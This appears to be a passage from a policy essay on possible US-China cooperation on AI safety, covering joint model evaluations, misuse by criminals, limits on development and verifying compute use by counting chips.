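Sharing testing methods requires more trust, because a good test of hacking ability can also help people learn to hack. Both countries have relevant experience. Werbach points to work by NIST, and to China's licensing assessments for chatbots and its register of algorithms. The two governments could begin by running the same test on a model anyone can download, such as Kimi K3. If K3 reached step 25 of CAISI's simulated attack in the Chinese test but step 17 in the American one, the two sides would know that their methods differed and could find out why, without exposing a closed model. Comparing closed models would be much harder, because each government would have to let the other test its country's models or ask it to trust the reported results.

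Both countries worry about criminal misuse of AI. In September, Xi said that they could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to the Chinese readout quoted by Lonergan. Kimmel asked seven former American officials and six participants in unofficial AI talks to rate 12 topics for value and feasibility. Chemical, biological and nuclear threats, biosecurity controls on models, and risks from non-state actors had some of the highest combined ratings. But the former officials thought productive dialogue was more likely than not on only two topics, nuclear risk and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The sample is small and comes from Kimmel's own contacts and referrals, but the former officials had negotiated with China.

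Fixing open-source software is the easiest part, because anyone can inspect a published repair, though a government may not disclose a flaw that its own spies use. Joint action against people is much harder. If American officials warned Chinese police about a gang using AI to extort money from hospitals, the police could arrest the gang, ignore it or recruit it. Washington would see the arrests but not the recruitment. Beijing might in turn ask for help against "misuse" by people whom Americans regard as dissidents.

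Limiting development is by far the hardest step. It has some support in the American industry. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, quotes Anthropic as wanting a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" as soon as possible. But Bresnick finds that neither government is interested in slowing down. Kimmel compares China's position to its nuclear policy, in which it appears to be building towards parity before negotiating limits.

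Brundage and Werner suggest tracking the use of computing power to verify commitments. Their model is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's nuclear test sites. Satellites alone would not be enough for AI. Epoch AI's high estimate for Huawei's Horinger site is nearly four times its low estimate, so a data center's owner could declare only about a quarter of its chips and still stay within such a range. Inspectors or devices inside the building could count the chips, but they would still have to distinguish training a new model from serving customers, and both governments would worry about spying.

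In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) proposes a more modest approach, "AI safety in parallel". Each country could tighten safety at home without a joint agreement, so neither would need to inspect the other's data centers. But either could relax its rules whenever it feared falling behind.
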